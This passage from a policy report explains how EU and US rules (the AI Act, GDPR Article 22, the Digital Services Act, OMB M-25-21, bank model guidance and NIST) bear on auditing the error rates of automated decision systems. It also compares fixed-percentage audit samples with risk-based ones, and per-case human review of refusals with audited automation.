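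A threshold with no expiry date stays in force until someone finds evidence against it, and an organisation that has stopped auditing will never find any. If the threshold has an expiry date, automatic acceptance ends unless someone produces new evidence for it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act (2024) places its main duties on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Reading invoices is not normally a high-risk use. Reading applications for public benefits may be closer to one, but the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

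For high-risk systems, four articles bear directly on confidence-banded review.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article generally doesn't require a person to look at every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

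Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define "appropriate". It also requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) can't determine from a stated average how often outputs above its own threshold are wrong.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system as the instructions direct. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is shorter than the 12-month life of the decision record above. An organisation that wants to compare error rates from year to year has to keep the logs longer.

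Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that the European Commission no longer has to impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The amendments also postponed the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26.

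| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as employment or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is a regulated product or its safety component | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| System already on the market by then and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

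The regulation's 2030 deadline is in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a new system for a public authority appears to follow the ordinary dates. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general. The regulation doesn't specify whether moving a threshold counts as a significant change in design.

Article 72's status is less clear because the postponement doesn't mention it. Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, concludes that post-market monitoring became applicable on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, and systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect yet. A provider would need legal advice before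 relying on either reading.

The amendments may also help organisations that want to compare error rates between groups of people. The European Union now allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data won't work, and they must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterward. The provision doesn't require anyone to make these checks.

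### Automated decisions and content moderation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

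In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to some scores. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Confidence-banded review can easily fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the system refuses an application and its confidence passes every threshold, no person has taken part in the decision. A later audit of a random 5% of refusals doesn't seem to change that for the other 95%. Even for reviewed cases, European data-protection authorities state in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulation sets no minimum number of errors that this person has to catch.

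The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a published error rate. Under Article 15, online services that moderate content must publish regular reports, though most small companies are exempt. If a service uses automated moderation, its reports must include indicators of the system's accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

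The Act doesn't define the error rate, so the figures can mean different things. Suppose a platform automatically removes 70,000 posts, 700 of them wrongly, and 70 of those 700 are restored on appeal. The platform could report that it reversed 0.1% of removals, although 1% were wrong. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the system missed. A random audit of removed and remaining posts would give a better estimate of the system's errors but need far more checks.

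### US federal rules and NIST's guidance

The main document for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite it for agencies' duty to monitor AI continuously. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The impact assessment includes an independent review and a formal acceptance of the risk, which fits the division of roles described above. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

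The bank guidance is much weaker. It replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance in April 2026 and mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance calls for banks to monitor their models and consider adjusting or rebuilding any model whose errors persistently exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. The same principles apply to vendor products, even when the vendor doesn't disclose how they work.

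This guidance excludes generative AI, so it could cover only part of a workflow. It would not cover a language model that reads invoices, but it probably would cover a separate statistical model that gives each reading a confidence score, because that model turns data into quantitative estimates. A fixed rule that accepts every reading scored above 0.95 might not count as a model on its own. A bank that followed these boundaries literally could validate the confidence scores without validating the readings themselves. However, the Federal Reserve says a bank's general risk management should determine what controls the excluded tools need.

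According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, the playbook for NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends recording how often people override the system, tracking errors and complaints, and documenting how disputed cases and exceptions were resolved. These records are useful, but an override rate is a correction rate and has the weaknesses described earlier.

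NIST's 2026 report is a survey of problems, and it describes best practices for monitoring as still at an early stage. Rao and colleagues list several open questions that affect threshold decisions:

- who should monitor a system, and who should fix the problems that monitoring finds
- whether the amount of monitoring should depend on risk
- how often to monitor, and which events should trigger an extra check
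- how to combine automated monitoring with human checks
- how monitoring differs from an audit

Participants also wanted agreed baselines and limits that would trigger corrective action. Some found it unclear what to do once an anomaly turns up, and others lacked reliable reference data for measuring performance. The decision record contains answers to several of these questions for one workflow, but NIST doesn't recommend particular answers.

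None of these laws or guidance documents sets a sample size for auditing accepted outputs or a general numerical limit on their error rate. An organisation that chooses a limit, such as 2%, therefore has to justify it by the harm that errors cause.

### Fixed percentages or risk-based samples

Many organisations check a fixed share of outputs, such as 5%. Matthew Arthurs argues against this in Insurance Thought Leadership. He imagines an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while its review team stays the same size. The insurer cuts its sample from 10% to 5%, which weakens human oversight though the written procedure looks the same. Arthurs would first decide which decisions AI may make, then match the checking to the possible harm, and add checks after events such as a model change or a rise in complaints. He is promoting his own governance framework, but he also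 cites the model bulletin for US insurance regulators, which ties controls to the potential harm to consumers.

In his example, the smaller percentage is a problem only if the checks are meant to catch errors rather than measure how often they occur. A 10% sample of 1,000 decisions is 100 checks, and a 5% sample of 5,000 is 250. The second sample gives a more precise error rate, because precision depends mostly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the percentage. But the number of unchecked decisions rises from 900 to 4,750, so many more errors go uncorrected.

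Fixed percentages have two advantages. Anyone can verify that an organisation checked 5% of its outputs, and if it draws the sample at random, the team that runs the system can't steer auditors away from the system's weak points. A risk-based plan depends on someone's judgment of risk. If that judgment relies on the confidence score, high-confidence errors will get the least attention.

A percentage is still a poor way to set sample size. Five percent of the 70,000 outputs in the high band is 3,500 checks, which may be more than the organisation needs. Five percent of a document type with 500 outputs is 25 checks, which would often miss even a 5% error rate. A better rule sets a minimum number of random checks for each group whose error rate matters, in case the risk has been misjudged, and adds targeted checks where errors would do more harm or something has changed.

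### Individual review or audited automation

The second dispute concerns decisions that affect people's rights, such as refusing a benefit. Supporters of individual review argue that everyone facing such a decision should have a person consider their case, because a low average error rate doesn't help someone whose application the system wrongly refused. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications a month, 100 of them wrongly. A random audit of 1,000 refusals would find about ten of the errors and leave about 90 uncorrected. Reviewers who checked every refusal and caught 80% of the errors would help 80 people. A reviewer can also consider circumstances that the application form doesn't cover.

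Supporters of audited automation reply that individual review is often superficial, as the Los Angeles court study described earlier suggests. Requiring a person to sign every decision could make people wait longer for an answer while only appearing to protect them. Auditors can examine a few cases much more carefully and may find a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, such as a form that the system misreads in one language.

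Reviewers also make false corrections. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct refusals, they approve 99 people who don't qualify while helping the 80 whom the system wrongly refused. If every mistake counts equally, review makes the results slightly worse. But wrongly refusing someone a benefit they need to live on may be far worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight each harm gets, which is a policy choice.

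An agency could combine the two approaches by approving applications automatically, subject to random audits, and having a person decide every refusal. The Digital Services Act offers a cheaper compromise for online platforms. It allows automated moderation decisions, but if a user complains, most platforms can't decide the complaint solely by automated means. This protects only people who complain. People who don't understand the decision or don't know about the procedure are less likely to complain, so auditors should include cases that nobody appealed in their random sample.

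The case for having a person review each refusal is strong when decisions seriously affect individuals, provided that reviewers have enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to change the outcome. The organisation should also measure how many wrong refusals reviewers catch, although neither the AI Act nor the General Data Protection Regulation explicitly requires this.
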